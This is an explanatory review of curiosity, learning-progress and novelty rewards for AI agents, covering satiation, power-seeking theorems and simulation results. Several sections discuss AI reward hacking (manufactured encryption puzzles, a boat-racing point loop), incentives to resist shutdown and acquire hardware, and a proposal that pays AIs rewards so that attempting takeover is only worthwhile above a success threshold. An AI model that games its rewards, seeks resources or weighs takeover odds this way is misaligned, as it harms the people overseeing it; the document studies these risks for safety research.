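Some researchers have hoped to avoid the problem by building a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option that is good enough, rather than a maximiser, which always looks for the best. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers a satisficer that aims for an average of nine paperclips and is satisfied once it is 90% sure of having made ten. Armstrong argues that if the satisficer can rewrite its own code, it can easily reach its target by turning itself into a maximiser, which would make at least as many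 paperclips on average.

A commenter on the post gave the example of a game show that starts with a coin toss. If the contestant, Sally, loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, she gets ten. As a satisficer with a target of nine, she would accept the nine, so her expected number of paperclips before the toss is 8.5, below her target. A maximiser would hold out for ten and average nine, so Sally can reach her target only by becoming a maximiser.

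The argument depends on whether the limit applies to the average outcome or to the reward itself. Armstrong's satisficer has a target for its average number of paperclips. One chance in 10^100 of making 10^101 paperclips would satisfy it, because the average is ten. An agent whose reward stops rising at nine paperclips would reject that gamble and take nine for certain. If Sally were such an agent, she would have no reason to rewrite herself, since nine and ten would be worth the same to her. Armstrong accepts this but considers this kind of agent a maximiser already, and says it might obsessively count its paperclips. Other commenters warned that either kind of agent might build a maximising helper to do the work, and that the helper might carry on after the agent was satisfied.

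Learning-progress rewards avoid part of this problem, because the agent is rewarded when its measured error falls and does not have to ensure that some fact about the world stays true. Once it has learned everything it can, it loses no future reward by being shut down. However, if the reward subtracts losses in skill, the agent loses reward when it forgets, so it has a reason to protect the memory and hardware that store its skills. If the reward ignores those losses, the agent no longer has that reason, but its total reward is no longer capped, because it can forget a skill and be rewarded again for relearning it.

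It is unclear how often real systems keep working just to make sure they have reached a goal. In a 2026 forum exchange about how AI models could develop open-ended goals, the person who started it dismissed this route, arguing that current models stop when a task looks finished. That is often true, although some language models overshoot targets even when the instructions state them explicitly.

### Manufactured problems

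Schmidhuber's theory of compression progress explicitly allows for an agent that has run out of things to learn to create more. The agent stores everything it observes and tries to find shorter descriptions of it, and its reward is the number of bits it saves by learning. It soon gets no reward in a dark room, which is already easy to compress, or from white noise, which has no shorter description. It gets the most reward from patterns that it can learn but has not yet learned, and it can create such patterns as well as find them. Schmidhuber presents both science and art as products of this drive.

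After Schmidhuber gave a talk on the idea in 2009, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out an easier way to earn the reward. The agent could build a device that encrypts a long run of 1s with a secret key and later reveals the key. A million encrypted 1s look like white noise and take up a million bits. Once the agent has a key of, say, 128 bits, it can replace the stream with the key and a short program, which saves nearly a million bits. The device then picks a new key and starts again. *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, uses this as an example of a general problem. A designer looks for the action that scores highest under a proposed goal, thinks of art and science, and approves. The AI searches a larger set of actions, including one that scores much higher but that the designer would consider nearly worthless.

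The reward from each of these puzzles eventually runs out completely, but the supply of puzzles never ends. The agent's daily reward depends on how many puzzles it can process, so doubling its computers could roughly double that reward. This gives the agent an open-ended reason to acquire hardware and electricity.

The outcome could also be harmless. If the agent's learning speed is fixed and it can already make puzzles as fast as it can solve them, more machines would not increase its reward, and it may use only a small part of one computer. Developers could even supply the puzzles themselves, which would easily satisfy the agent's curiosity but leave it doing no useful work.

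Measuring progress by information gain helps to some extent. An agent that knows how the device works is uncertain only about the key, so it would receive a reward of at most 128 bits per round instead of a million, but it would still receive this reward in every round. A stricter remedy is to measure improvement only on a fixed set of tests drawn from the real world, because learning the key to one stream of 1s would not improve the results of any of those tests. Like the fixed list of goals, this makes the agent less flexible.

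Copying human curiosity more closely may not produce a drive that ends, either. In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Looks (2010) agrees that the compression progress theory counts as interesting some things that people find dull. Looks also argues that people prefer rewards structured to keep them from being satiated too soon, and that this preference often overrides their preference for compression progress.

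### When other drives take over

A 2026 proposal would use satiation to manage advanced AI systems that have picked up unintended preferences in training. Developers would identify which of these preferences are easy to satisfy, and satisfy them as long as they did not catch the AI undermining their control. The most likely candidate is a desire for high scores, which developers can satisfy by awarding full marks without changing the model that the public uses. To decide how large a reward to give, they would offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed amount and a gamble on getting more. They would then give the AI this reward after every task, perhaps with a small bonus for good work.

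In the proposal's main example, the AI would not give up a guaranteed reward of 1 for anything that carried more than a 1% risk of getting 0. It would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success exceeded about 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep their promise to reward it. An AI that fully trusts its developers would need a 99% chance of success, but one that thinks there is a 50% chance they will break their promise would need only about 50%.

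Finding out what an AI wants may be difficult. The proposal's author offered Claude Opus 4.6 either a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for good work, or a 90% chance of getting whatever cheap thing it wanted most. The model generally denied having preferences. It reluctantly chose the donation in one of two runs and rejected both options in the other.

The greater danger comes from any preferences that remain unsatisfied. Suppose 90% of an AI's motivation is an easily satisfied desire for reward and 10% is a long-term desire for power. Once developers satisfy the 90%, only the desire for power still influences its choices, and the AI may behave almost as though power were all it wanted. According to the proposal, satiation is probably a bad idea in that case. If the remaining 10% is a sincere desire to help, the same rewards might produce an AI that behaves as though it were entirely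 helpful. Developers would therefore need to know what the 10% consists of before they began.

The payments can still deter an AI that also wants power from trying to gain it, because the AI could lose them. Suppose it values the payments at 0.9 and power at 0.1. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, and failure means losing the payments, the AI gains 0.1 × p on average and loses 0.9 × (1 − p), so the attempt is worth making only if p is above 90%. An AI that wanted only power, and had none, would have no payments to lose.

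An agent that has finished learning lacks this deterrent. Once a learning-progress agent is satiated overall, its future intrinsic reward is zero whether or not it cooperates, so any other reward, however small, determines what it does. On this point, the homeostatic model of hunger looks better for safety than learning progress, because a recurring need that developers can meet gives an agent a continuing reason to cooperate.

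The proposal is not presented as a solution for AI systems vastly more powerful than people. A satisfied AI may also stop trying hard. For example, it might give up after its code fails a test, when the desire for reward would have kept it going. Developers could train it to work hard again, but that training might make it harder to satisfy.

The opening post in the forum exchange on open-ended goals named three possible sources of any remaining ambition: open-ended tasks, rewards that accumulate with no finishing point or penalty for time, and, very unlikely, training that happens to create an open-ended goal inside the model. In a known case of the second, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Renewable novelty rewards also closely fit the description of the second source, whereas learning progress in a fixed world has a finishing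 point.

The opening post also argued that useful intermediate aims, such as gathering resources, should lapse once the main goal is complete. Others replied that a goal such as being helpful is never complete, that today's models may stop only because they lose track of long tasks, and that people will deliberately ask AI systems to improve the world without limit. One participant argued more generally that complete indifference between two options is rare, so a capable mind will nearly always find something it prefers to doing nothing. If that is right, overall satiation would seldom last. The participant offered no evidence from trained systems and said they had no good written defence of the view to cite.

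### How much power an agent would seek

An agent can have an incentive to acquire something without having an incentive to take over the world. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that writers on AI risk often overlook this difference. He says they need to show that many AI systems would seek power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity, but they tend to show only that power would be useful for many goals. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many goals too, but he would not rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

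Thorstad's main target is a set of theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that can enter one of several rooms or let itself be shut down. Shutdown is a single state that leads nowhere else, whereas a room leads to several states. Of all the ways to assign any given list of rewards to these states, at least as many favour entering a room, which keeps more states within reach, as favour shutdown. In this sense, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

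Thorstad replies with a thought experiment called Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same counting method implies that most agents will go there. Either developers have an easy way to make AI systems harmless, or the count is little guide to what an agent will do. Thorstad favours the second conclusion. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he argues that being able to write down the opposite values does not make it likely that he could have ended up with them. In the earlier *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems.

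This criticism applies to curiosity rewards too, because the designer of a curious agent picks one particular reward, and we can infer little about it from a count over all possible reassignments. But no theorem is needed to show that an agent with a coverage reward will seek out many states, because it is rewarded for reaching them. Such an agent would choose Dreamland over the outside world if Dreamland were large enough. A Dreamland of a million states offers an entropy reward of up to 13.8 per step, compared with 9.2 for an outside world of 10,000 states. A learning-progress agent would soon finish learning about sheep, so Dreamland would keep attracting it only if there were new puzzles there.

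Thorstad's confidence rests partly on the moral understanding of language models. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused for sensible reasons. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system would do when acting on its own. It is also irrelevant to a robot or game-playing agent trained only on curiosity rewards, which has read nothing about right and wrong. If the door in the locked-territory example belongs to someone else, the agent still gains 35 by opening it, unless its designer has added a penalty for the intrusion.

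### Exploring without a curiosity reward

A capable agent may investigate and expand even without a curiosity reward. Nate Soares, in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, separates three meanings of curiosity: something people enjoy for its own sake, a drive that evolution gave them, and a set of behaviours that help in understanding the world. Soares argues that an effective AI needs the behaviours but can get them without the enjoyment or the drive, for example by working out that a piece of information is likely to be useful.

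*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how an AI could investigate odd details without enjoying it. The AI could notice from past cases that such details sometimes matter for reasons nobody foresaw. It might then adopt a policy of always investigating a strange squawking noise, but digging up discoloured soil only when that takes little effort. It would refine the policy as results came in.

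The supplement also describes an AI that wants to consume the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might spend its first million years, and the resources of a galaxy, trying every plausible recipe. Once further improvements became negligible, it would turn all the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found. This extreme thought experiment shows that an agent can keep acquiring resources after it stops exploring, so a limit on its curiosity would not restrain that acquisition.

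Some readers of Soares's post disagreed about whether AI systems will be curious by default. One expected capable minds to have curiosity drives because such drives effectively improve an agent's models and abilities during training. Another argued that curiosity emerges only under certain conditions, such as when an individual lives long enough for the benefits of learning to outweigh the effort. Robots that pool their experience might need very little curiosity. The first view fits the results from tasks with rare rewards, where agents could not learn without curiosity. But an agent that needed a curiosity reward to get started may no longer need one by the time it is capable enough to be dangerous.

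Exploration can also endanger the agent itself. Schmidhuber assumed that a better understanding of the past can only help an agent, and explicitly set aside the possibility that curiosity might "kill the cat". Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) examined that possibility mathematically in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any world that a computer could simulate, it eventually does as well as any agent could from its current position. The paper proves that such an agent must keep trying everything forever.

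Suppose the agent tries some sequence of actions five times and then never again. Its experience so far can't rule out a world in which the sixth attempt would bring maximum reward forever. In that world the agent does badly, so it is not asymptotically optimal. The same reasoning applies after any number of attempts, so an asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying. If one of the things it keeps trying has even a 1% chance of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 1 in 23,000. With probability 1, the agent eventually either destroys itself or becomes unable to, and Cohen and colleagues call this second outcome incapacitation.

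A fading incentive to explore does not prevent this. Two of the agents they reviewed, BayesExp and Inq, explore according to how much information they expect to gain. The total information is finite, so both agents explore less and less often, but they never stop for good. The result still applies to both.

An agent that simply maximises its expected reward can stop exploring. In Cohen and colleagues' example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on. There is an even chance that the date never comes. At the first step, trying the uncertain action is worth 0.5875 on average, which is more than 0.5, so the agent should explore. If it tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will ever give a reward drops to 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent does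 better by never trying again. This agent doesn't have to try everything, but it is no longer guaranteed to eventually find the best action.

The theorem assumes that the agent cannot obtain near-maximum reward forever. Cohen and colleagues note that an agent could stop exploring if its developers decided to provide such a reward and designed it to recognise their decision. This resembles the proposal to satiate AI preferences, although existing asymptotically optimal agents would continue to try everything even with such a reward. Cohen and colleagues also designed an alternative agent, Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. Over time, its performance at least matches the mentor's, and its chance of deferring falls to zero. In a simple simulation with irreversible mistakes, it did better than both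 the asymptotically optimal agents and its own weak mentor. The safety of Mentee's exploration depends on how well the mentor avoids dangerous actions.

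## Simulation experiments: exploration with learning-progress and novelty rewards

A designer who chooses a learning-progress reward for safety reasons may get an agent that explores less well. Researchers can measure any such loss in simulation by running the same agent with different curiosity rewards and comparing how much of a world it discovers, how accurately it learns to predict that world, or how many points it scores.

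Novelty rewards have a longer record of high scores, mostly on Atari games, than learning-progress rewards, which have been tested in much smaller experiments. *Montezuma's Revenge* became a standard test because the player must fetch a key past several deadly obstacles before scoring any points. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda and three colleagues reported the first agent to beat the average human score on this game without copying human play or reading the game's internal state. In 2020, Never Give Up, which multiplies episodic by lifelong novelty, averaged 8,400 points on *Pitfall!*, where earlier agents without those two aids had scored nothing. Its successor, Agent57, beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games of the usual Atari collection in the same year. According to *Human-level Atari 200x Faster* (2022), Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion frames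 of play to do this. Never Give Up and Agent57 also used recurrent memory and large-scale parallel training, so their novelty rewards account for only part of their results.

### How Learning Progress Monitoring works

Learning Progress Monitoring, the method introduced in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, trains two neural networks. The dynamics model predicts the agent's next observation from its current observation and action. The error model predicts how large the dynamics model's error was before its latest update. The program then repeats these steps:

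1. The agent acts and receives a new observation.
2. The program compares the observation with the dynamics model's prediction and takes the logarithm of the mean squared error.
3. It adds this error to a queue of recent errors, which has a fixed length.
4. The error model estimates the error that the previous version of the dynamics model would have made in the same situation.
5. The intrinsic reward is this estimate minus the current error. Until the queue is full, the reward is zero.
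6. After a set number of steps, both networks train on the stored data.

If one update halves the mean squared error in predicting a swinging door, the learning-progress reward is 0.69. For a television showing static, the update leaves the error about the same, so the reward is zero on average.

A simpler design would save the previous dynamics model and test it on the new observation. The paper proves, under simplifying assumptions about noise, that comparing against a single earlier model can give a negative reward even when the agent has gained information, while comparing against the expected earlier error cannot. But if the second network overestimates the earlier error somewhere, the agent earns a reward there without learning anything.

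The first experiment used images of handwritten digits to check whether the reward fades. An image of a 0 always led to the same image again, while a 1 led to a random image of a digit from 2 to 9. Over five runs, the rewards for both transitions fell to zero after about 150 training steps. AMA, a method that estimates the noise and subtracts it from the prediction error, took about 400 steps and gave the two transitions different rewards along the way. EDT, an episodic novelty method, continued to give a higher reward for the random digits. No agent chose actions in this test, so it concerns only the reward signal.

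### Exploration with and without noise

In the MountainCar experiment, the agents controlled a simulated car whose engine was too weak to drive straight out of a valley, so it had to rock back and forth. The researchers removed the usual rewards and placed three reward points at random. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many each method reached during training, using five random seeds. The noisy version added a control that froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers whenever it was set above zero.

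| Method | What it rewards | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| IDF | Prediction error on features that actions influence | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| EME | Episodic bonus based on a distance between states | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| EDT | Episodic bonus based on the steps between states | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Learning Progress Monitoring | Recent fall in prediction error | 76.5% | 67.0% |
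| Random network distillation | Mismatch with a fixed random network | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| AMA | Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |

Without noise, Learning Progress Monitoring came fifth of seven. It probably did not rank low because its reward runs out, since the rewards of the two best methods also run out in a world without randomness. An ensemble's reward disappears once its models agree, and prediction error disappears once the model is accurate. Both methods also beat the two episodic bonuses, whose rewards renew each episode. How fast a reward fades and how accurately a program measures it may matter more here than whether it eventually ends.

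With noise, Learning Progress Monitoring had the highest average coverage and lost only 12.4% of its noise-free coverage. IDF fell from 90.9% to 12.8%, as expected of a method that fails when the agent holds the television's remote control. Learning Progress Monitoring's lead over the ensemble is uncertain. If the published spreads are standard deviations, its lead of six points is smaller than the standard error of about seven, while the ensemble's lead without noise was more than three times its standard error. The evidence that the ensemble does better without noise is therefore stronger than the evidence that Learning Progress Monitoring does better with it.

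Another experiment took place in a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit, built in the 3D simulator MiniWorld. The agents had no task and saw the maze as colour images. One condition had no noise, another had a wall of flickering random pixels, and in the third, choosing to stand still replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Averaged over the three conditions and ten runs, agents using Learning Progress Monitoring visited 1,347.6 places, 95.3 more than agents using the next-best method.

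The text of *Beyond Noisy-TVs* claims that Learning Progress Monitoring had the highest coverage in every condition, but a figure caption lists EDT as the best in the noise-free maze, with 1,276.1 places visited. According to the caption, Learning Progress Monitoring visited 1,434.0 places with the flickering wall and 1,340.0 with the photographs. Its overall average of 1,347.6 implies that it visited about 1,268.8 places without noise, seven fewer than EDT. The caption therefore seems to be right, and the noise-free result is practically a tie. Learning Progress Monitoring also visited 165 more places with the flickering wall than without noise. Random pixels should not help an agent explore, so even averages over ten runs may vary considerably.

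Learning progress had a much larger advantage in a test that measured prediction instead of coverage. In *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020) placed a simulated robot in the middle of a room, where it could only turn and look. Each quarter of the room contained balls, and the robot could see only one quarter at a time. In the mixed room, the balls stayed still in one quarter, moved back and forth in another, moved at random in a third, and showed a lifelike behaviour in the fourth, such as one ball chasing another or a ball playing peekaboo. In the noisy room, three of the four quarters contained random movement. The researchers repeated the test with eight versions of the lifelike behaviour.

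The next table compares each method with a robot that turned at random. A score of 2 means about half the final prediction error.

| Reward | Mixed room | Noisy room |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, compared with a long average of past models | 7.83 | 13.79 |
| Progress, compared with the model one update earlier | 2.20 | 2.46 |
| Random network distillation | 1.25 | 0.85 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.62 | 0.76 |
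| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.59 |

In the noisy room, all three methods without a progress reward did worse than turning at random, because they watched the random balls. The ensemble, which did fairly well in the noisy MountainCar, failed here because its models' predictions for random movement never converged. The size of the winning margin is less certain, because the standard error on the score of 7.83 is 3.57 and the plotted error bars use only the best five of ten runs. The robot also received the balls' coordinates directly, so it did not have to interpret images.

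### Measuring progress over a longer period

The two progress rewards in this experiment differ only in the period over which they measure the change in the network's error. One measures it over a single update, which changes the network so little that the difference in error is too small to guide the robot. With this reward, the robot paid no particular attention to the lifelike balls in seven of eight tests. Rewarding progress over one update also worked poorly in Bhaskara and Wang's 2026 grid, where it did worse than a random walk. Learning progress can therefore do poorly because it is measured badly, even when satiation plays no part.

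Storing many old copies of the network would take too much memory. Kim and colleagues kept a single old model and moved it slightly towards the current one after each update:

old model = 0.9995 × old model + 0.0005 × current model

The old model then lags about 2,000 updates behind. The robot looked mostly at the lifelike balls early in training and lost interest once it could predict them, so its behaviour showed satiation for an individual skill. But the lag delays satiation, because the robot can keep earning reward for learning it has already finished. If the current model stops changing, 37% of the gap between the two models' weights remains after 2,000 updates, and 0.7% remains after 10,000. A designer who lengthens the lag to improve exploration therefore also delays satiation.

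### Atari games

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* tested agents on six Atari games with 128 random seeds. The researchers gave the agent two extra idle actions, and in the noisy version, choosing one of them replaced the screen with a random photograph. Learning Progress Monitoring did best in four of the six games. With noise, its score fell by 3.9% on *Space Invaders* and 4.7% on *Up'n Down*, and rose by 0.3% on *Ms. Pac-Man*. EME had the highest score on *Space Invaders* without noise but lost its entire score when noise was added.

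These results show that a learning-progress bonus doesn't necessarily harm an agent's play. They are weaker evidence about difficult exploration, because a player of *Space Invaders* can score within seconds by shooting an alien. *Montezuma's Revenge* is a harder test, and Learning Progress Monitoring earned meaningful scores in it within 20 million steps. Random network distillation took 50 million steps according to the paper's text, and the competing methods needed at least 40 million to reach similar scores according to a figure caption. Never Give Up scored nothing in 50 million steps, but the researchers had to reimplement it, and the original system trained on billions of frames.

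Bellemare and colleagues' older pseudo-count agent, which was rewarded for novelty, may have been just as fast. It needed at most 50 million frames to reach its 15 rooms, or 12.5 million steps if each step lasts four frames, as is usual in Atari research. The two experiments differ too much for a fair comparison, but the pseudo-count result casts doubt on the idea that novelty rewards are inherently slow on this game.

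The intrinsic reward in the new experiment declined for most of the first 20 million steps, but the agent's coverage of the game kept growing. The reward then rose sharply when the agent entered a part of the game it had not seen before. The game's own points and the randomness in the agent's actions may have helped it get there.

### Worlds that change after the agent has learned them

A reward that runs out should hurt an agent most when something new appears in a familiar place. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues tested this in 135 classes of artificial worlds, each with 100 states. Their information-gain reward falls to zero as the agent learns how its actions move it between states. Their novelty reward has the same formula as the coverage reward and never runs out. Comparing the two is close to a direct test of a reward that runs out against one that does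 not, although information gain is related to learning progress rather than identical to it.

The researchers hid a goal in each world in one of three ways:

- **From the start:** the goal was present throughout, and agents seeking information gain found it fastest.
- **Late, with an announcement:** the goal appeared after 2,000 steps, and the agent learned its location. Agents trained on information gain again did best, because they had the most accurate map.
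- **Late, without an announcement:** the goal appeared after 2,000 steps, and the agent had to come across it. Novelty agents did best.

By the time of the unannounced goal, the information-gain agents had little left to learn. All their actions had almost the same expected reward, so they chose nearly at random. Random choices kept them in parts of the world that are easy to enter and hard to leave. The average time between visits to a state is one divided by the share of steps the agent spends there. An agent that visits 100 states equally often returns to each one every 100 steps on average, but it returns to a state that gets only 0.1% of its visits every 1,000 steps on average.

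A mixture of three parts information gain to one part novelty came close to the best result in all three tests. But the novelty reward continues after the information gain has ended, so the mixture does not run out and lacks the property that made information gain alone attractive for safety.

Facts that change gradually cause a similar difficulty. Linke, Ady and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, using a task without movement. At each step, an agent chose which of several hidden numbers to sample, and a separate predictor tracked each one. In the simplest test, one number was constant, two varied randomly around a fixed average, and one drifted. Over 1,000 steps, the drifting number would typically move by about 10 on a scale from −50 to 50. The ideal agent would soon stop sampling the other three and keep sampling the drifting one.

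An agent whose predictor keeps up with a drifting number earns little from a reward for improvement, because the predictor is not improving. But the predictor's error would grow if the agent stopped sampling. Linke and colleagues compared 14 rewards across more than 50,000 combinations of settings, with 200 runs of each, and found that rewards requiring improvement could lead to poor choices in such tasks. One reward, given only when the variance of a predictor's estimates fell, performed so badly that the researchers left it out of their main results. They kept a version that rewards the absolute change in variance. Using the absolute value removes the limit on total reward and can be useful in a world that keeps changing.

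The most reliable designs rewarded the amount by which each predictor changed, as long as the predictor could regulate its own learning. Linke and colleagues used an algorithm that makes larger adjustments when successive errors point in the same direction and smaller ones when they alternate. Errors on a noisy number alternate, so the predictor almost stops adjusting and the reward fades. On a drifting number, the adjustments and the reward continue. The agent therefore samples noisy and fixed numbers less but keeps sampling the drifting one. The study did not include novelty counts, which in this task would make the agent sample every number equally often.

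### The layout of the world and the danger in it

A world's layout can also reverse the ranking. Gruaz and colleagues built some worlds with a "sink", a room that many one-way connections lead into and few lead out of. An agent seeking information gain tries every untested action, so it keeps ending up in the sink. A novelty agent avoids this frequently visited room and discovers new states faster. In other worlds, the researchers arranged most states in a line or a branching tree. Novelty agents were among the best at discovering states in the line and among the worst in the tree. They sometimes took a known route to a rarely visited state instead of trying a new action, and so missed whole branches. MiniWorld and MountainCar each have only one layout, so results from either one cannot establish a general ranking.

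Rewarding information gain also led to more risk in *From Curiosity to Competence*, where agents explored a grid with slippery ice and with lava that ended the episode. Over 10,000 steps and five rounds, the agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most states but often died, because it kept testing the ice and slid into the lava. An agent rewarded for empowerment, or control over its future states, stayed where it started and never died. An agent rewarded for the sum of the two explored most of the grid, avoided the ice once it recognised that it could not control its movements there, and discovered the most states per death.

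The study also tested an agent that learned from images for a million steps, and the combined reward helped it less. This agent's information gain measured how much each new image changed its estimate of the current state. Unpredictable movement on ice can provide this reward indefinitely, as repeated throws of a die would. An information-gain reward may therefore run out for one agent but not for another.

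Learning-progress agents can do well in some dangerous environments. In a maze with deadly lava, Learning Progress Monitoring reached the goal about as often as a prediction-error method over five seeds, and both did much better than the other methods.

### Good explorers can be acquisitive

In these experiments, rewards that run out did well when an agent had limited time to learn a stable world full of random distractions, but badly when valuable things appeared late or facts kept changing. Results were mixed in stable worlds without such distractions, and the loss in MountainCar could have causes other than satiation.

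None of the experiments measured acquisitive pressure, and their scores can even be misleading about it. In the noisy MiniWorld mazes, the learning-progress agent covered more territory than any rival, partly because the rivals spent time on the noise. That is a success if the goal is a capable explorer, but a designer who worries about expansion might prefer an agent that kept watching the noise.

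A test of acquisitive pressure would need to make agents give something up to reach new territory, as with the locked door, and record how much each agent was willing to give up. It would also need to let the agent do nothing. The information-gain agents in Gruaz and colleagues' worlds had to act at every step, so they wandered when their reward ran out, and the experiment could not show whether they would otherwise have stopped.

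## Curriculum and robot experiments: choosing goals by learning progress

Researchers can also use learning progress to choose what an agent practises, instead of using it as a reward. A program keeps a list of goals, such as stacking one cube on another, and tracks how often the agent succeeds at each. Before each attempt, the program picks a goal, favouring those whose success rate has recently changed. The agent then earns an ordinary reward for reaching that goal. Researchers call such a program an automatic curriculum.

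Under a curriculum, an agent that has mastered stacking the cubes still earns the full reward whenever the program sets that goal, but the program becomes less likely to set it. Any pressure to keep acquiring new skills therefore comes from the rule that picks the goals and the list it picks from.

### The selection rule

Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, use a simple version of the rule. Their agent spends about a tenth of its attempts testing itself, and the program records each result as 1 for success or 0 for failure. It then follows these steps:

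1. Average the most recent results for each goal to get its current success rate.
2. Subtract the average for the equally long period before that.
3. Ignore any minus sign, so that a loss counts as much as a gain.
4. Pick goals in proportion to the size of the change, but make a small share of the picks at random.

As a formula, with N goals and a share ε of random picks:

chance of picking a goal = ε / N + (1 − ε) × |change for that goal| / (sum of |changes| for all goals)

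Suppose an agent has four goals and the program makes 20% of its picks at random. The last column shows what would happen if the program counted only gains.

| Success rate | Change | Chance of practice | Chance if only gains count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 0.96 | +0.01 | 7% | 9% |
| 0.30 to 0.50 | +0.20 | 44% | 81% |
| 0 to 0 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.80 to 0.60 | −0.20 | 44% | 5% |

The agent practices the nearly mastered goal little more than the one it has never achieved. Because progress is measured as an absolute value, the agent also returns to the skill it is losing and practices it as much as the skill it is gaining. Absolute progress would have no cap if it were used as a reward, but here it only guides the choice of what to practice. The random picks reveal when an impossible goal becomes learnable or an old skill begins to decline.

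The rule has no stopping condition. It divides each change by the total, so only relative sizes matter, and the chances would be the same if all four changes in the table were a hundred times smaller. If every change were zero, the formula would divide zero by zero, so the designer has to decide what happens. In that case, Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, have the program pick uniformly from the whole list, and practice continues until the training budget runs out.

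Measured progress is also partly due to chance. If the program averages 100 attempts at a time, a goal with a steady 50% success rate will appear to change by about 5.6 percentage points from one average to the next, compared with only about 1 point for a goal with a steady 99% success rate. Mastered skills therefore fade from the curriculum more completely than skills that have stalled partway. Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, give an example of a stalled skill from the video game *Minecraft*. An agent can collect jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle, so if it starts there 20% of the time, its success rate cannot exceed 20%.

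Comparing success rates over a longer interval reduces the noise but makes the measurement more out of date. Kanitscheider and colleagues derive the approximate squared error of the estimate:

squared error ≈ 2σ² / (n × Δt²) + ¼ × c² × Δt²

Δt is the interval between the two measurements, n is the number of attempts in each, σ² is the variance of a single result, and c measures how sharply the learning curve bends. The best interval is (8σ² / (n × c²))^(1/4), so the program needs 16 times as many attempts per measurement to halve the interval. Colas and colleagues acknowledge that the delay in their estimates keeps the agent practising some skills after it has mastered them.

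### Robots that moved on

The play-mat robot from 2007 worked on a similar principle, but it chose actions instead of goals and measured progress by how much its predictions improved. Oudeyer and colleagues had the robot divide its experience into regions, each with its own predictor and its own record of errors. When a region contained too many examples, the robot split it in two. The robot usually took the candidate action whose region had shown the largest recent fall in error, but it took some actions at random.

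They first tested the method on a simulated two-wheeled robot that shared a room with a toy and tried to predict how far away the toy would be after each action. The robot could make sounds in three pitch ranges. Sounds in one range made the toy move at random, and sounds in another made it jump to the robot, so the distance was always close to zero. Sounds in the third range stopped the toy, and the distance then depended on how the robot drove its wheels. The robot began by trying everything. After about 250 actions it concentrated on making the toy jump, and once it could predict the result, it switched to the sounds that stopped the toy. It largely avoided the sounds that made the toy move at random.

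A robot that acted at random learned about the stopped toy faster at first, because a third of its sounds fell in that range. The curious robot overtook it after about 3,000 actions. Across 100 repetitions, the curious robot finished learning that part of its world about 2.6 times as fast.

The physical robot was a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, which could turn its head, bash with a leg, and crouch to bite. It could sense whether an object was visible, whether it had something in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in most detail, it first acted at random, then spent a while only looking around, then bit in all directions, and then bashed in all directions. Later it concentrated on looking at one toy, learned to bite the toy that it could bite, returned to biting a little later, and finally learned to bash the other toy.

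Each experiment with the physical robot took most of a day, so the researchers trained a model of the play mat on several thousand recorded actions and ran 200 simulations. In 34% of them, the robot progressed from looking to untargeted biting and bashing, and then to targeted biting and bashing. Every run included a period of regular successful biting, and 78% included a period of regular successful bashing.

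Oudeyer and colleagues call an activity that currently offers the most learning progress a "progress niche", and note that such niches disappear as the robot learns to predict them. They compare the robot's drive to those that maintain food or heat, but this drive aims to keep learning progress as high as possible rather than at a set level. When the robot has used up one niche, it therefore looks for another.

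In 2013, Adrien Baranes and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer applied the idea to goals that a robot sets for itself. Their algorithm, SAGG-RIAC, as Colas and colleagues describe it, repeatedly divides a wide range of goals into smaller regions and concentrates on those with the most progress. The range might be all the points on a table that a robot arm could try to touch. Dividing the table into smaller squares helps the robot find the points it still misses, but it doesn't add new points to the range. Once the robot can touch every point within its reach, it has nothing new to learn from dividing the table further.

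CURIOUS used a simulated robot arm at a table with two cubes. There were four achievable types of goal: moving the gripper to a point, pushing a cube, placing a cube in a chosen position, and stacking the cubes. The program measured progress for each type and then picked a specific target at random. It used the same measurements to choose which past experiences the agent learned from again. In one run, the agent learned the four types in the order listed. It made little further progress on moving the gripper after 10,000 episodes, and little progress on placing or stacking cubes before 35,000.

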